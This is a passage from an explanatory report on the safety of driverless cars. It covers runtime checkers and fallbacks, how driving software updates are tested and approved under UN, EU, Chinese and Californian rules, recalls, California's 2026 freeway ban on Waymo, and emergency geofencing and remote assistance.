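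A checker that tests ten trajectories a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so one wrong rejection per million decisions would mean a false alarm about every 28 hours of driving. Developers can measure this rate before they connect the checker to the brakes by running it in the background and recording what it would have rejected. They also need to know how many of the trajectories it tested were dangerous, because a checker that rejected nothing would raise no false alarms but would miss every dangerous trajectory.

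*AutoAgent0* (2026) measured what a checker gains and costs in a simulator, on a benchmark that includes many rare and difficult situations. Its checker scores each trajectory much as NAVSIM does. The researchers added the checker and then other components to a driving network that they left unchanged:

| System | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
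| With the checker | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With better perception for the checker | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |
| The same, with perfect perception | 0.110 | 90.3% |

The checker alone prevented nearly four-fifths of the collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded because the car had only a cautious fallback when the checker rejected its plans. Both figures then improved with better perception, which came from a separate detector, comparisons between cameras and lidar, and a vision-language model that assessed what was in the scene. This supports giving the checker a different view of the road from the driver's.

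The checker still triggered the fallback 54 times per kilometre without recovery manoeuvres and 20 times per kilometre with them, or once every 50 metres. Passengers would not tolerate such frequent interventions on an ordinary street, although these routes were unusually hard.

In a separate comparison on 160 routes, adding a version of RSS that could only request braking lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6%, while the full *AutoAgent0* system reached 83.8%. These results show that a sound rule for detecting danger isn't enough if the car has no good way to continue, though they don't refute the RSS distance formula.

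### When stopping is the wrong response

A driverless car's simplest fallback is to stop, whereas an aircraft can keep flying on its simpler controller. Stopping may be dangerous on a railway crossing or halfway through a lane change. *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor* (Krook, Svensson and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses a separate planner to bring the car to a safe position, and a formally verified supervisor to control when the car switches to that planner. The planner still needs information about which positions are safe, and pulling over isn't always right either. For example, Cruise's car should have stayed where it was after it hit a pedestrian in San Francisco.

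The recovery manoeuvres in *AutoAgent0* include creeping forward, going round an obstacle and reversing. A vision-language model chooses one, and the checker tests the resulting trajectory. If the checker rejects it, the model uses the reason to adjust the manoeuvre or choose another. This raised the success rate from 74% to 83.4%, but collisions nearly tripled, because moving past an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it. The model also takes seconds to decide, which may be fast enough when the car is stuck behind a lorry but is too slow when it is about to hit something.

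### Safe driving into a closed road

A car can keep its distance, obey the speed limit and still drive into a closed road, as Waymo's cars did at freeway work zones in Phoenix. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested this kind of failure in a highway simulator. They deliberately introduced faulty commands that made the car skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or use up its fuel allowance. Each type of checker faced the same 108 runs:

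| Checker | Successful runs | Faults detected | Restricted-zone violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex, checking vehicle safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Trip rules, checking the present state only | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Vehicle safety and trip rules, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The Simplex checker was bound to miss these faults because it had no information about checkpoints or restricted zones. The third row is more informative, because its checker detected many of the faults, though often too late to save the trip. It also intervened about 30 times per run. The checker that looked ahead intervened about five times and could still keep the car from committing to a bad route. Each check took less than a tenth of a millisecond, so a car could easily run it alongside a collision check.

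More than a quarter of the runs still failed. On a real road, the checker would also need up-to-date information about closures. If it used the same outdated map as the route planner, both would treat a closed road as open.

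## Which parts may change once the car is on the road?

The map has to change while the car is in service, because a runtime checker with last month's map will approve a trip along a road that closed last week. Other parts of the system must change too, because tyres wear, cities move bus stops and developers find mistakes in their software. These changes differ mainly in how much of the car's original testing still applies.

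### Four kinds of change

In the simplest kind of change, the program stays the same and only its data changes. When the traffic model raises its estimated travel time for B–D from 300 seconds to 480, the route planner runs the same code with the new number. Engineers can test that code in advance with any travel time, even an unrealistic one.

A car can also adjust a few parameters within limits, as Autoware does with its estimate of steering offset. The developer decides beforehand which parameters can change and by how much. With two adjustable parameters, such as openpilot's tyre stiffness and steering ratio, engineers can test the four combinations of extreme values and some values in between. The number of extreme combinations doubles with each added parameter, so 20 parameters have about a million.

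In central learning, the developer replaces the driving software itself with a new release. It trains a network on data pooled from many cars, tests it and installs the same version in every car. The network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, then stay the same until the next release.

If cars learned driving behaviour onboard, each would change its own weights as it drove. A car that was honked at whenever it waited behind a bus might learn to pull out sooner. Nobody would have tested that version before it drove in traffic, and no other car would have it.

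Some methods fall between these kinds. Engineers could test a learned correction, such as the one for tyre forces in *SPLIT*, much like a bounded parameter if the developer capped its size.

A driverless taxi company might manage the changes like this:

| Module | What changes | How often | Who decides | Tests beforehand | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic model | Travel times | Every few seconds or minutes | The traffic service, automatically | Limits on plausible values | Replace the value or let it expire |
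| HD map | Closures, speed limits, lane edges | Minutes for a closure, days for a new lane layout | The map team | Reports from several cars, simulated drives | Restore the previous map |
| Route planner | Penalties, prohibited roads | When the weather, rules or service area change | The fleet operator | Trial route searches | Restore the previous settings |
| Perception, prediction and planning | Network weights and code | Every few weeks or months | The developer, plus an authority if the change affects approval | The full release process | Reinstall the previous release |
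| Vehicle controller | Steering offset and similar estimates | During each trip | The car, within the developer's limits | The whole permitted range | Reset to the factory value |
| Runtime checker | Rules, assumed braking | Rarely | A safety team separate from the planning team | Recorded safe and dangerous trajectories | Reinstall the previous version |

### From a near miss to a new release

Suppose several cars in a fleet have braked hard for cyclists who came out from behind a stopped bus. Nobody was hurt, but the developer wants the cars to slow down earlier.

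The developer first has to collect examples. A car records far more data than it can upload, so it saves the seconds around certain events, such as hard braking or a request for remote assistance. This misses cyclists the car never detected, because it didn't brake for them. So the developer also needs examples from other sources, such as complaints from cyclists or a larger network that searches ordinary recordings for missed objects.

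People or software then label the recordings with where each cyclist was and when the sensors could first have detected them. The developer trains a new version of the network on these examples mixed with older ones, because training on the new examples alone could make the network worse in situations it used to handle well.

Engineers next run the new version in simulation. They can vary one recorded near miss by making the cyclist faster, the bus longer or the road wet. They also repeat the older tests and check each situation where the new version did worse, because a better average can hide new errors.

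After that, the new version can run in the background on real cars, without control of the steering or brakes, while engineers compare its plans with those of the current version. A small group of cars then starts using it to drive.

A staged release like this reveals common faults much sooner than rare ones. Suppose 50 cars each drive 200 miles a day, for a total of 10,000 miles. If the old version braked hard ten times a day across the group and the new one does so 20 times, the difference will probably be clear within a day or two. But at the human rate of one police-recorded crash every 500,000 miles, the group would average one every 50 days. The developer can't wait for enough crashes to show whether the crash rate has doubled, so it has to rely on near misses and simulation.

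If the new version drives badly, the developer can roll the cars back to the old one. That brings back the late braking for cyclists, and it works only if the old software can still read the current map and calibration files. Rolling back is even less useful after a recall, because the previous release contains the defect. The developer then has to restrict where the cars drive until it has a repair, as Waymo did with freeways in May 2026.

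### Waymo's critic

Waymo automates part of this process with a model it calls the Critic. Waymo says the Critic searches for bad driving in the millions of miles its cars drive each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. It assesses safety and compliance with traffic law, as well as how smoothly the car turns and comfortably it brakes. Engineers can then spend their time on the most complicated cases.

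In its 2025 account of its AI, Waymo described how these findings lead to a new release. Developers create better alternatives to the driving that the Critic flagged and train the new version on them. That version then drives in the simulator, where the Critic checks whether the problem is gone. Simulation also provides events too rare or dangerous to stage on a road, such as a vehicle suddenly cutting across three freeway lanes.

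Waymo says that without a good critic, the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". But the Critic can miss the same things as the driving software. If neither recognises a chain across a driveway, the Critic may rate the car's approach as smooth and lawful until the car hits the chain.

Engineers can estimate how often the critic misses some kinds of mistakes by hiding known examples in the recordings. If they insert 100 examples of cars passing too close to cyclists and the critic flags 90, it probably misses about a tenth of such cases. They can't use this method to estimate the miss rate for kinds of mistakes they haven't thought to insert.

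### Why developers freeze the weights

If the weights are frozen, test results apply to every car with the same release. If the checksum computed from a car's software files matches that of the tested release, the car has the same weights. If each car in a fleet of 3,000 learned from its own experience, there would soon be 3,000 versions, and testing one would provide little evidence about the others.

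This matters more when engineers can't explain a network's decisions. CLEPA, which represents Europe's car suppliers, argued in *Artificial Intelligence* that regulators should not demand full disclosure of algorithms. It reasoned that good tests before sale reduce the need to know why a driving system made a decision, as long as the decision was right. That is reasonable for a fixed network. But if the network changes after those tests, its owner has neither an explanation of its decisions nor test results for its current weights.

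Investigators also need to establish which software was driving. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles, requires the car to record events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres and aborted lane changes. Each record must identify the software present at the time. If a car had been changing its own weights, it would have to save those weights as well as the version number for investigators to reproduce its decision.

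If the software is frozen between releases, a car that misjudges a new kind of roadworks today will misjudge it again tomorrow, and so will every other car in the fleet. But one car's experience can improve all of them at the next release. The engineer Eric Drexler uses this advantage in a wider argument about how to build AI.

Cars with identical model weights can still drive differently because their maps, tyres and sensors differ. The Commission therefore also requires the maker to have processes for managing wear, particularly of sensors, and new traffic scenarios throughout the vehicle's life. Its rules require driving systems to support software updates.

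### UN Regulation 156

The main international rules on updates come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where countries inside and outside Europe agree on common vehicle regulations. Under *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), a carmaker needs a certificate for its software update management system, the processes it uses to prepare, check and install updates. Each vehicle type then needs its own approval.

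Before an update, the maker has to work out whether it affects an existing type approval, an authority's certification of the vehicle design. It must check whether the update would change entries in the approval documents, whether the old test results would still cover the vehicle, and whether any changed function would affect the approval. For each update, the maker records:

- what the update is for and which systems it may affect
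- which of those systems have type approval, and whether they still meet the requirements
- whether the maker asked an authority to approve the update
- confirmation that the update passed verification and validation

The maker therefore makes the first judgement about whether to involve the authority. The regulator can inspect the process and the records to guard against a wrong or convenient answer.

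The regulation tracks approved software with a software identification number, or RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of the regulation that covers the system. UL, a testing company, gives the example of steering, which falls under Regulation 79, so the number would start with "RX79", followed by the maker's identifier for that version of the steering software. The EU's driverless-car rules have an equivalent called R2022/1426SWIN.

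The maker has to change the RXSWIN when a modification leads to a new or extended approval, but two releases can have the same RXSWIN if the maker has established that the second doesn't need one. An inspector can use the RXSWIN to check which approval the software belongs to, but may need the detailed version number to identify the exact weights the car is using.

Regulation 156 also requires the maker to tell the user what an update changes, how long installation will take and which functions will be unavailable. If installing the update during driving could be unsafe, the car must not be drivable until installation has finished. UL explains that a failed or interrupted update must be reversible. This protects against a partly installed program, but not against one that installs correctly and makes the car drive badly.

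### Does every new model need approval?

The UN working group on automated vehicles discussed this question in September 2022. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the carmakers' representative supported the group's view that any new version of AI software relevant to type approval needed approval under Regulation 156 before deployment. An expert from the UN's telecommunications agency said developers would need to freeze and test such software first. The American representative questioned whether AI needed regulation at all.

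UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) is less strict. It recommends that updates "shall not significantly modify certified functions without resuming certification". The word "significantly" allows routine improvements but leaves makers and authorities to argue about which improvements are routine. The number of changed weights is a poor guide, because a small adjustment to a network could change how the car responds to cyclists, while a complete retraining could leave its driving almost the same.

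In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed auditing the maker's AI processes instead. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the proposal would introduce an "AI Management System" alongside the existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover how the maker handles data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors cars in use. The authority would then not need special procedures to test the AI in each product, and would not have to approve every updated model again.

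The best argument for the Dutch approach is speed. If a developer finds that its cars brake late for cyclists and an authority takes three months to approve the fix, the cars either keep the fault during that time or stay off the road. A developer that expects delays may also save up small fixes for one large release, which makes it harder to find the cause if something gets worse.

A maker can follow a good process and still produce a bad model. An auditor can confirm that the maker ran its tests and reviewed the failures, but may not notice that none of the tests included a trapped pedestrian. Authorities could reduce this risk by running secret tests of their own on a sample of releases. They could also still require approval when a maker adds a new kind of road, removes a sensor or changes how the car responds after a crash.

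Carmakers and suppliers may not welcome another management system. In September 2026, their associations objected to a different proposal because it could require the same management systems to be approved two or three times, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Does any rule forbid onboard learning?

Neither Regulation 156 nor the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles bans continuous learning outright. The European Commission's 2022 regulation says the maker must "document the data processing if continuous learning algorithms are implemented", which suggests that such algorithms are allowed. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation but left this sentence unchanged. The EU's AI Act, which mostly leaves vehicles to their own approval rules, also provides for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. It doesn't treat a change as substantial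 if the provider specified it in advance and the original assessment covered it.

Regulation 156 doesn't fit onboard learning well. It defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, and it requires a new RXSWIN for certain changes that the manufacturer makes. When a car adjusts its own weights, it receives no package and the manufacturer changes nothing directly, so a lawyer might argue that the update rules don't apply. But the car would still have to conform to its type approval, and the manufacturer would have to show that every version of the software the car might produce was safe.

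A UN working document on AI in vehicles contains the clearest statement against onboard learning. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, regulated safety systems do not learn through incremental training in the field, and retraining creates a new version that needs fresh validation and a controlled update under Regulation 156. The working document describes accepted practice but isn't binding. The 2024 guidance isn't binding either, and the UN group changed its title from "resolution" to "guidance document" during drafting.

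These rules don't clearly forbid onboard learning, but it would be very hard to approve. A maker could probably get approval for an estimate of steering offset by testing its whole range, but it could not test a network this way because the weights might take any value. *Towards AI-Driven Automated Driving Systems_Homologations Perspective* identifies continuous learning as a key difficulty and describes traditional, static approval as increasingly inadequate.

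The UN has not decided how to distinguish adjustment from learning. In June 2026 its vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, including UN Regulation 185. The work planned for the next phase includes "software parameter adaptation" and "system updates and thresholds". The group responsible starts work in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

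### China's update rules

China regulates over-the-air updates according to what they affect. An April 2022 notice from its industry ministry requires carmakers to register every update. Registration is enough unless the update affects properties such as safety or energy use, in which case the carmaker must also submit evidence that the car still complies with the law. Updates to automated driving at Level 3 or above, where the system does the driving while it is active, need the ministry's approval.

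In February 2025, the ministry and the market regulator tightened these rules and barred carmakers from using updates to conceal defects. A mandatory standard for software updates, GB 44496-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Another standard, GB 44721:2026, covers the driving itself. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

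The approval requirement takes the opposite approach to the Dutch proposal. It gives the government a chance to stop a bad release before it reaches any cars, but makes frequent small improvements more difficult. Onboard learning of driving behaviour would be hard to reconcile with the requirement, because the ministry can't approve in advance a version that the car will create by learning on the road.

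### What recalls have repaired

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government usually intervenes only after it finds a defect. Public records therefore often list software repairs as recalls, even if the car never goes to a garage.

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo was pulling over in a Phoenix alley to collect a passenger when it hit a wooden utility pole at about 8 mph (13 km/h), with no kerb between the pole and the roadway. According to news reports of the recall, the software had given the pole a low "damage score", so the planner treated hitting it as less serious than it was. The map also didn't show the road's hard edge. Waymo recalled all 672 of its driverless cars, corrected the score and added the edge to the map.

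The new score should help cars avoid similar poles anywhere, including in alleys with mapping errors. The new edge keeps cars away from the side of this one alley, even if they fail to recognise the pole. Although the edge is only map data, it changes where cars can drive.

Other recalls involved different parts of the system:

| Recall | What happened | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, February 2022 | Cars could roll slowly through stop signs | It switched off the function that allowed this |
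| Cruise, April 2023 | A car ran into the back of an articulated bus | Prediction of how articulated vehicles move |
| Waymo, February 2024 | Two cars hit the same pickup, which was facing backwards while under tow | Prediction of how towed vehicles move |
| Waymo, May 2025 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Software for detecting and avoiding them |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Cars passed stopped school buses | Driving behaviour around school buses |

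Tesla could turn off rolling stops because its developers had written them as a separate function. If an end-to-end network had learned the same habit from human drivers, there might be no separate function to turn off. Tesla would then have to retrain the network or add a rule outside it, and check that the rest of the car's driving had not become worse.

A recall can come months after the software has changed. Waymo had finished installing the software for gates and chains by the end of December 2024, more than four months before the recall. A recall also doesn't prove that the repair worked. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars were still illegally passing its buses after the company had updated the software.

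### A travel time, a speed limit and new weights

Map data can affect how a car drives. The new road edge in Phoenix changed the driving, and in San Francisco a wrongly mapped lane edge helped set the Cruise car moving again with a pedestrian underneath. A rule that let traffic data change freely while vehicle control stayed fixed would be easy to enforce and right about most travel times, but it would also allow unrestricted changes to data that affects the driving.

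The rule is also wrong for vehicle control, because a controller that could never correct its steering offset would drive worse as the car aged. A small, limited correction is safer than none. It makes more sense to classify an update by what it could make the car do and whether the developer has tested that whole range of effects.

Only the route planner uses the new travel time of 480 seconds for B–D, for example, and the worst usual result is a slower trip. The service can therefore publish it without review, as long as prohibited roads are stored separately. If the developer instead relies on penalties to keep cars off unsafe roads, such as the steep track from C to D, the same update needs much more checking.

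A new speed limit can also change how the car drives. If an update wrongly raises the limit from 50 km/h to 80, the car's stopping distance at a braking rate of 4 m/s² rises from 24 metres to 62, not counting the distance it travels before braking. The company should check the new limit against road signs or an official record before a car uses it. The car can usually accept a lower limit sooner, but a false limit of 30 km/h on a motorway could make it slow down in front of a lorry.

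European approval documents treat the map as part of the driving system. The Commission's information form lists "maps and positioning" among the major components, beside sensors and control units. For automated valet parking, the 2026 amendment requires the operating manual to include a process for assessing planned changes to the conditions the system was designed for. Reversing the direction of a car park ramp would have to be assessed through that process, even if the car's software stayed the same. A single corrected speed limit doesn't necessarily need a new type approval, but the maker needs an approved way of handling such corrections.

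New network weights can affect every manoeuvre, so they need the full release process. If a developer changes the weights only to improve braking for cyclists behind buses, the change may also affect how the car recognises motorcycles or judges a gap in traffic. The developer therefore has to repeat the older tests too, then decide whether the results in the approval documents still cover the car. If they don't, the maker needs a new or extended approval, however small the intended change was.

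## Who can inspect, restrict or stop each part?

If new network weights need a new approval, an authority has to judge evidence that the developer collected about its own car. Once the car is in service, more people can step in, but none of them has access to every module. A state can close its freeways to the car, a fire officer can order it out of a street, and a remote assistant can tell it that a traffic light has lost power. After a crash, investigators can read its records.

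### What the UN regulations require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two regulations for automated driving systems, one under each of the two agreements countries use to set common vehicle rules. UN Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 agreement, whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It covers vehicle categories that include cars, buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under the 1998 agreement, which the United States has signed. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each signatory then starts its own process for putting some or all of the text into national law, or explains in writing why it can't.

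Regulation 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so. The treaty process takes longer than UN News suggested in June, when it reported that the rules would take effect in about a month.

Both regulations rest on three kinds of evidence. The maker submits a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It needs an audited safety management system for finding hazards, testing for them and dealing with incidents. It must also monitor its cars in service and report how they perform. A UN session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describes the drafts as relying more on these three than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria.

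A pass/fail test for a cyclist coming out from behind a stopped bus might use one dummy cyclist, one speed and one bus, and a developer could tune the car to pass it. In a safety case, the manufacturer would claim that the car slows down enough for any reasonably foreseeable cyclist, and would support the claim with simulations, track tests and road trials, the three kinds of testing that GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists. The authority can then question each step, for instance whether rain degrades the simulated cameras' view as much as the real ones'. A late amendment, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) summarises, helps by making manufacturers document the limits of their simulation tools.

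This is a better way to examine a learned driver than a short list of tests, but it leaves much to each authority's judgement. In September 2026, the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment instructions, and that some instructions have no matching requirement. Two authorities could therefore accept different evidence for the same car. A guidance document should reduce the differences, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists March 2027 as the possible adoption date, after the regulation is due to take effect.

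Monitoring has gaps too. Serious crashes are rare, so authorities also want measures that give earlier warning. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission presentation that tested two such measures on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, which means that if an analyst picks one crash and one stretch of normal driving at random, the measure rates the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. Following distance is useful for spotting a fleet that has begun to follow too closely, but it would not help with a car that drives alone into a closed lane, because there is no vehicle in front of it.

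### Routes, maps and AI

The UN rules cover the tactical and operational functions of driving, so the passenger or fleet operator still chooses the route, such as whether to take the bridge or the ring road.

California regulates routes more directly. *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, requires manufacturers to certify that their cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside their operational design domain. The route planner's list of prohibited roads is one obvious way to meet that requirement, and the manufacturer is responsible for that list.

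The state regulates route planning for heavy driverless lorries in detail. The lorries may use only specified routes, and may use local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less only if those roads lie on a direct route between places such as depots and distribution centres. If a road closes, whoever picks the detour can't rely only on a commercial mapping program that doesn't show where lorries may legally go. The lorry may take another route for safety, but not to save a customer time.

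The same rules cover maps. A manufacturer must have a process for updating them continually as roads change. If somebody else owns the car, the manufacturer must not let it drive itself on public roads until it has the latest validated map and software updates. An owner who ignores an update therefore loses automated driving, which is inconvenient but safer than letting the car rely on outdated speed limits.

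Rules for AI have been harder to write. In December 2025, associations of carmakers and suppliers asked the UN group to clarify the draft's statement on AI (GlobalAutoRegs, *Clarification of statement on use of artificial intelligence*, 2025). California requires the safety case to address "artificial intelligence safety" and allows the DMV to consult outside experts about it. However, the state's list of changes that need an amended permit mostly concerns where, when and how fast the cars drive. It includes adding a new type of road or a new area and raising the top speed by more than 15 mph, but not replacing the driving network.

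### Japan's paper on end-to-end systems

In October 2026, Japan wrote a paper for the UN group about cars in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. According to the summary by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan accepts that these systems can respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to introduce in new places, because they depend less on HD maps. Its concerns are mostly about inspection. An authority can see little of how the network reaches a decision, may be unable to reproduce it, and may never find the root cause of an accident.

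Japan proposes that the group identify the main issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, before amending the regulations. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group plans at least two rounds of changes, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028.

A special rule for end-to-end systems would be difficult to apply, because developers use the term for very different designs. Regulating the property Japan is concerned about would make more sense. An authority could require any maker, whatever the car's architecture, to show that it can replay a recorded decision and get the same trajectory. An end-to-end car might pass if its maker had saved the inputs and the exact weights, while a modular car with poor records would fail.

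### Can an authority approve the driving system without the car?

The UK's paper from the same month considers approving a driving system as a "separate technical unit", a part that an authority approves on its own before a carmaker fits it to a vehicle. Tyres and lamps are already approved this way. A supplier could then have its system audited once and sell it to several carmakers, instead of repeating a similar assessment for every model.

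The UK also lists the difficulties, including how to split the requirements, whether companies would withhold information from each other, and who would be legally responsible. An engineer can test a lamp separately from the car, but how safely a driving system follows the car in front depends on the brakes it controls. In the earlier example at 72 km/h, a car with guaranteed braking of 6 m/s² needed a gap of 22 metres, while one with only 4 m/s² needed 40 metres. If an authority approved the software for braking at 6 m/s² and a carmaker installed it in a heavy van that could only guarantee 4 m/s², the van would follow far too closely, even though the software company and the carmaker had each met their own specifications.

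The UK suggests a flexible approach in which the supplier and the carmaker share the safety management requirements and validate the system in real vehicles. This would save less work than approving the system separately, the way tyres are approved, but the assessment would still cover the vehicle's brakes.

The United States has no equivalent approval, because carmakers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with possible chapters on safety cases, work zones and remote assistance, and will take comments until at least July 2027. For now, a company needs a state permit to run driverless taxis in California.

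### How California took Waymo off the freeways

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones there on 18 May 2026, and that restrictions and corrective actions followed. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. In June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones. It gradually resumed the rides from late July, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026).

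The repairs did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down.

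On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public on 17 November. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that it applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere it had offered them, in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The DMV has no authority in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, but the cars there presumably had much the same software.

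As of 19 November, the restriction was still in place. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has given no date for a decision. Waymo says it is working with the state to resume service. The company continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and provides more than half a million rides a week on other roads.

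Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed to its safety record. It says that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than comparable human drivers. The DMV had the better argument, because that average, though impressive, is weak evidence about this hazard. The cars on Route 101 hit nobody, so the incident would not appear in crash statistics, but a worker might have been standing in the lane at the next closure. The fact that three cars entered the same closure also suggests a shared fault rather than coincidence.

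### Why a road ban is faster than a repair

Waymo can comply with the order by changing the route planner while its engineers work on the driving software. Suppose that in the four-junction example the road from B to D is a freeway and the others are ordinary streets. The operator marks B–D as prohibited, the search returns the route through C, and the trip takes 600 seconds instead of 540. Perception, prediction and planning are unchanged, so they still contain the fault.

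The operator has to enter B–D as prohibited rather than give it a high routing weight, and exempt cars with a specialist at the wheel.

The DMV could easily verify a freeway ban by requesting the fleet's recorded positions and checking whether any driverless car had been on a freeway. Proving that the repair works takes much longer. By the rule of thumb used earlier for crash rates, a car would have to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering one to show, with 95% confidence, that it enters fewer than one in 1,000. Simulation can supply many of these encounters, provided that the simulated cones and signs are as untidy as real ones.

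A narrower restriction might have kept Waymo's cars off only those freeways with roadworks. But the operator would then need a complete, current list of closures, and the cars would still have to recognise any missing from it. A ban on all freeways needs only a map of the freeways. It is crude, and it pushes trips onto streets with more junctions and pedestrians, where the cars may also meet roadworks. It still makes sense as a temporary measure, because workers on a freeway have little protection from a car that enters their lane at full speed.

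In April 2026, the DMV gained more precise powers to restrict a company's permit when a problem doesn't justify suspending it entirely. It can limit the company's fleet size, hours, area, types of road or permitted weather, or require a person in the car. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act at once against an imminent hazard. The company can ask for a hearing, but the request doesn't suspend an immediate order. To get the restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

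### Emergency orders to leave an area

A fire or a gas leak can make a street dangerous within minutes, long before the DMV could issue an order. Since 1 July 2026, California's police, firefighters and emergency dispatchers have been able to send driverless-car companies an "emergency geofencing message". According to FindLaw (2025), which publishes the statute, the message identifies a place by its address, junction or coordinates and sets an initial duration that the official can extend. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

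The two minutes cover only sending the instruction, and the cars may take longer to obey it. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 1.7 kilometres in that time, so one that was a kilometre away when the official sent the message could reach the fire before its route changed. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a stricter duty: cars inside the area must leave and no more may enter. But when companies objected that the draft rules went beyond the statute, the department changed its definition of the area to match the statute's wording, according to its statement of reasons.

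For a car outside the area, the instruction works like the freeway ban, and the route planner removes the roads from its search until the order expires. A car already inside is harder because every way out may lead past the fire or over a hose, and the other modules must get the car past these safely. An officer may prefer the car to stay where it is.

The law therefore also gives emergency workers a direct way to control a car. They must be able to reach a remote operator within 30 seconds, by telephone or through a voice device on the car, and the operator must be able to immobilise the car or move it as they direct. If the car has a manual override, police and firefighters must have access to it and be trained to use it.

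This will work best if it is set up in advance, because a company has up to 30 business days to give an official the information needed to start sending messages. A fire chief who first asks during a wildfire may be too late. The company also needs to check who sent each message, because someone imitating a dispatcher could clear a district of driverless taxis.

### What a remote assistant can and can't do

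"Remote operator" can mean several different jobs. In another October 2026 paper, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the UK sorted them into four categories:

| Category | What the person does | Who drives |
|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables the automated driving features until somebody lifts the order | Nobody, once the car has stopped |
| Remote fleet management | Observes the cars | The car |
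| Remote assistance | Gives the car information | The car |
| Remote driving | Steers, accelerates and brakes | The person |

Suppose a driverless taxi reaches a junction where the traffic light is dark. It stops and sends a question with its camera images to a remote assistant. The assistant confirms that the light has no power, or suggests another path if cones block the usual one. The car then decides when to go. If a cyclist crosses just after the assistant answers, the car should wait, because the answer described the light and the car is still responsible for avoiding the cyclist.

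This division makes sense because the images arrive with a delay. An assistant can still use slightly old images to answer a question about a dark traffic light, but someone using them to steer would react to a cyclist who had already moved. The assistant's answer can still cause a crash. If the light is red and the assistant reports that it is dark, the car may enter the junction in front of traffic with a green light. A runtime checker would stop the car from hitting a vehicle it had detected, but perhaps not from running the light.

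Sometimes a person should have a veto as well. After the Cruise collision, Koopman proposed that a car that has probably hit a pedestrian should not move without remote approval. This would give a remote assistant control over that one decision and leave the rest of the driving to the car.

### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions, some of them long enough to block traffic, and the company suspended its service.

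Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a traffic light that is out as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm this. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with failed lights that day. But so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that requests backed up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

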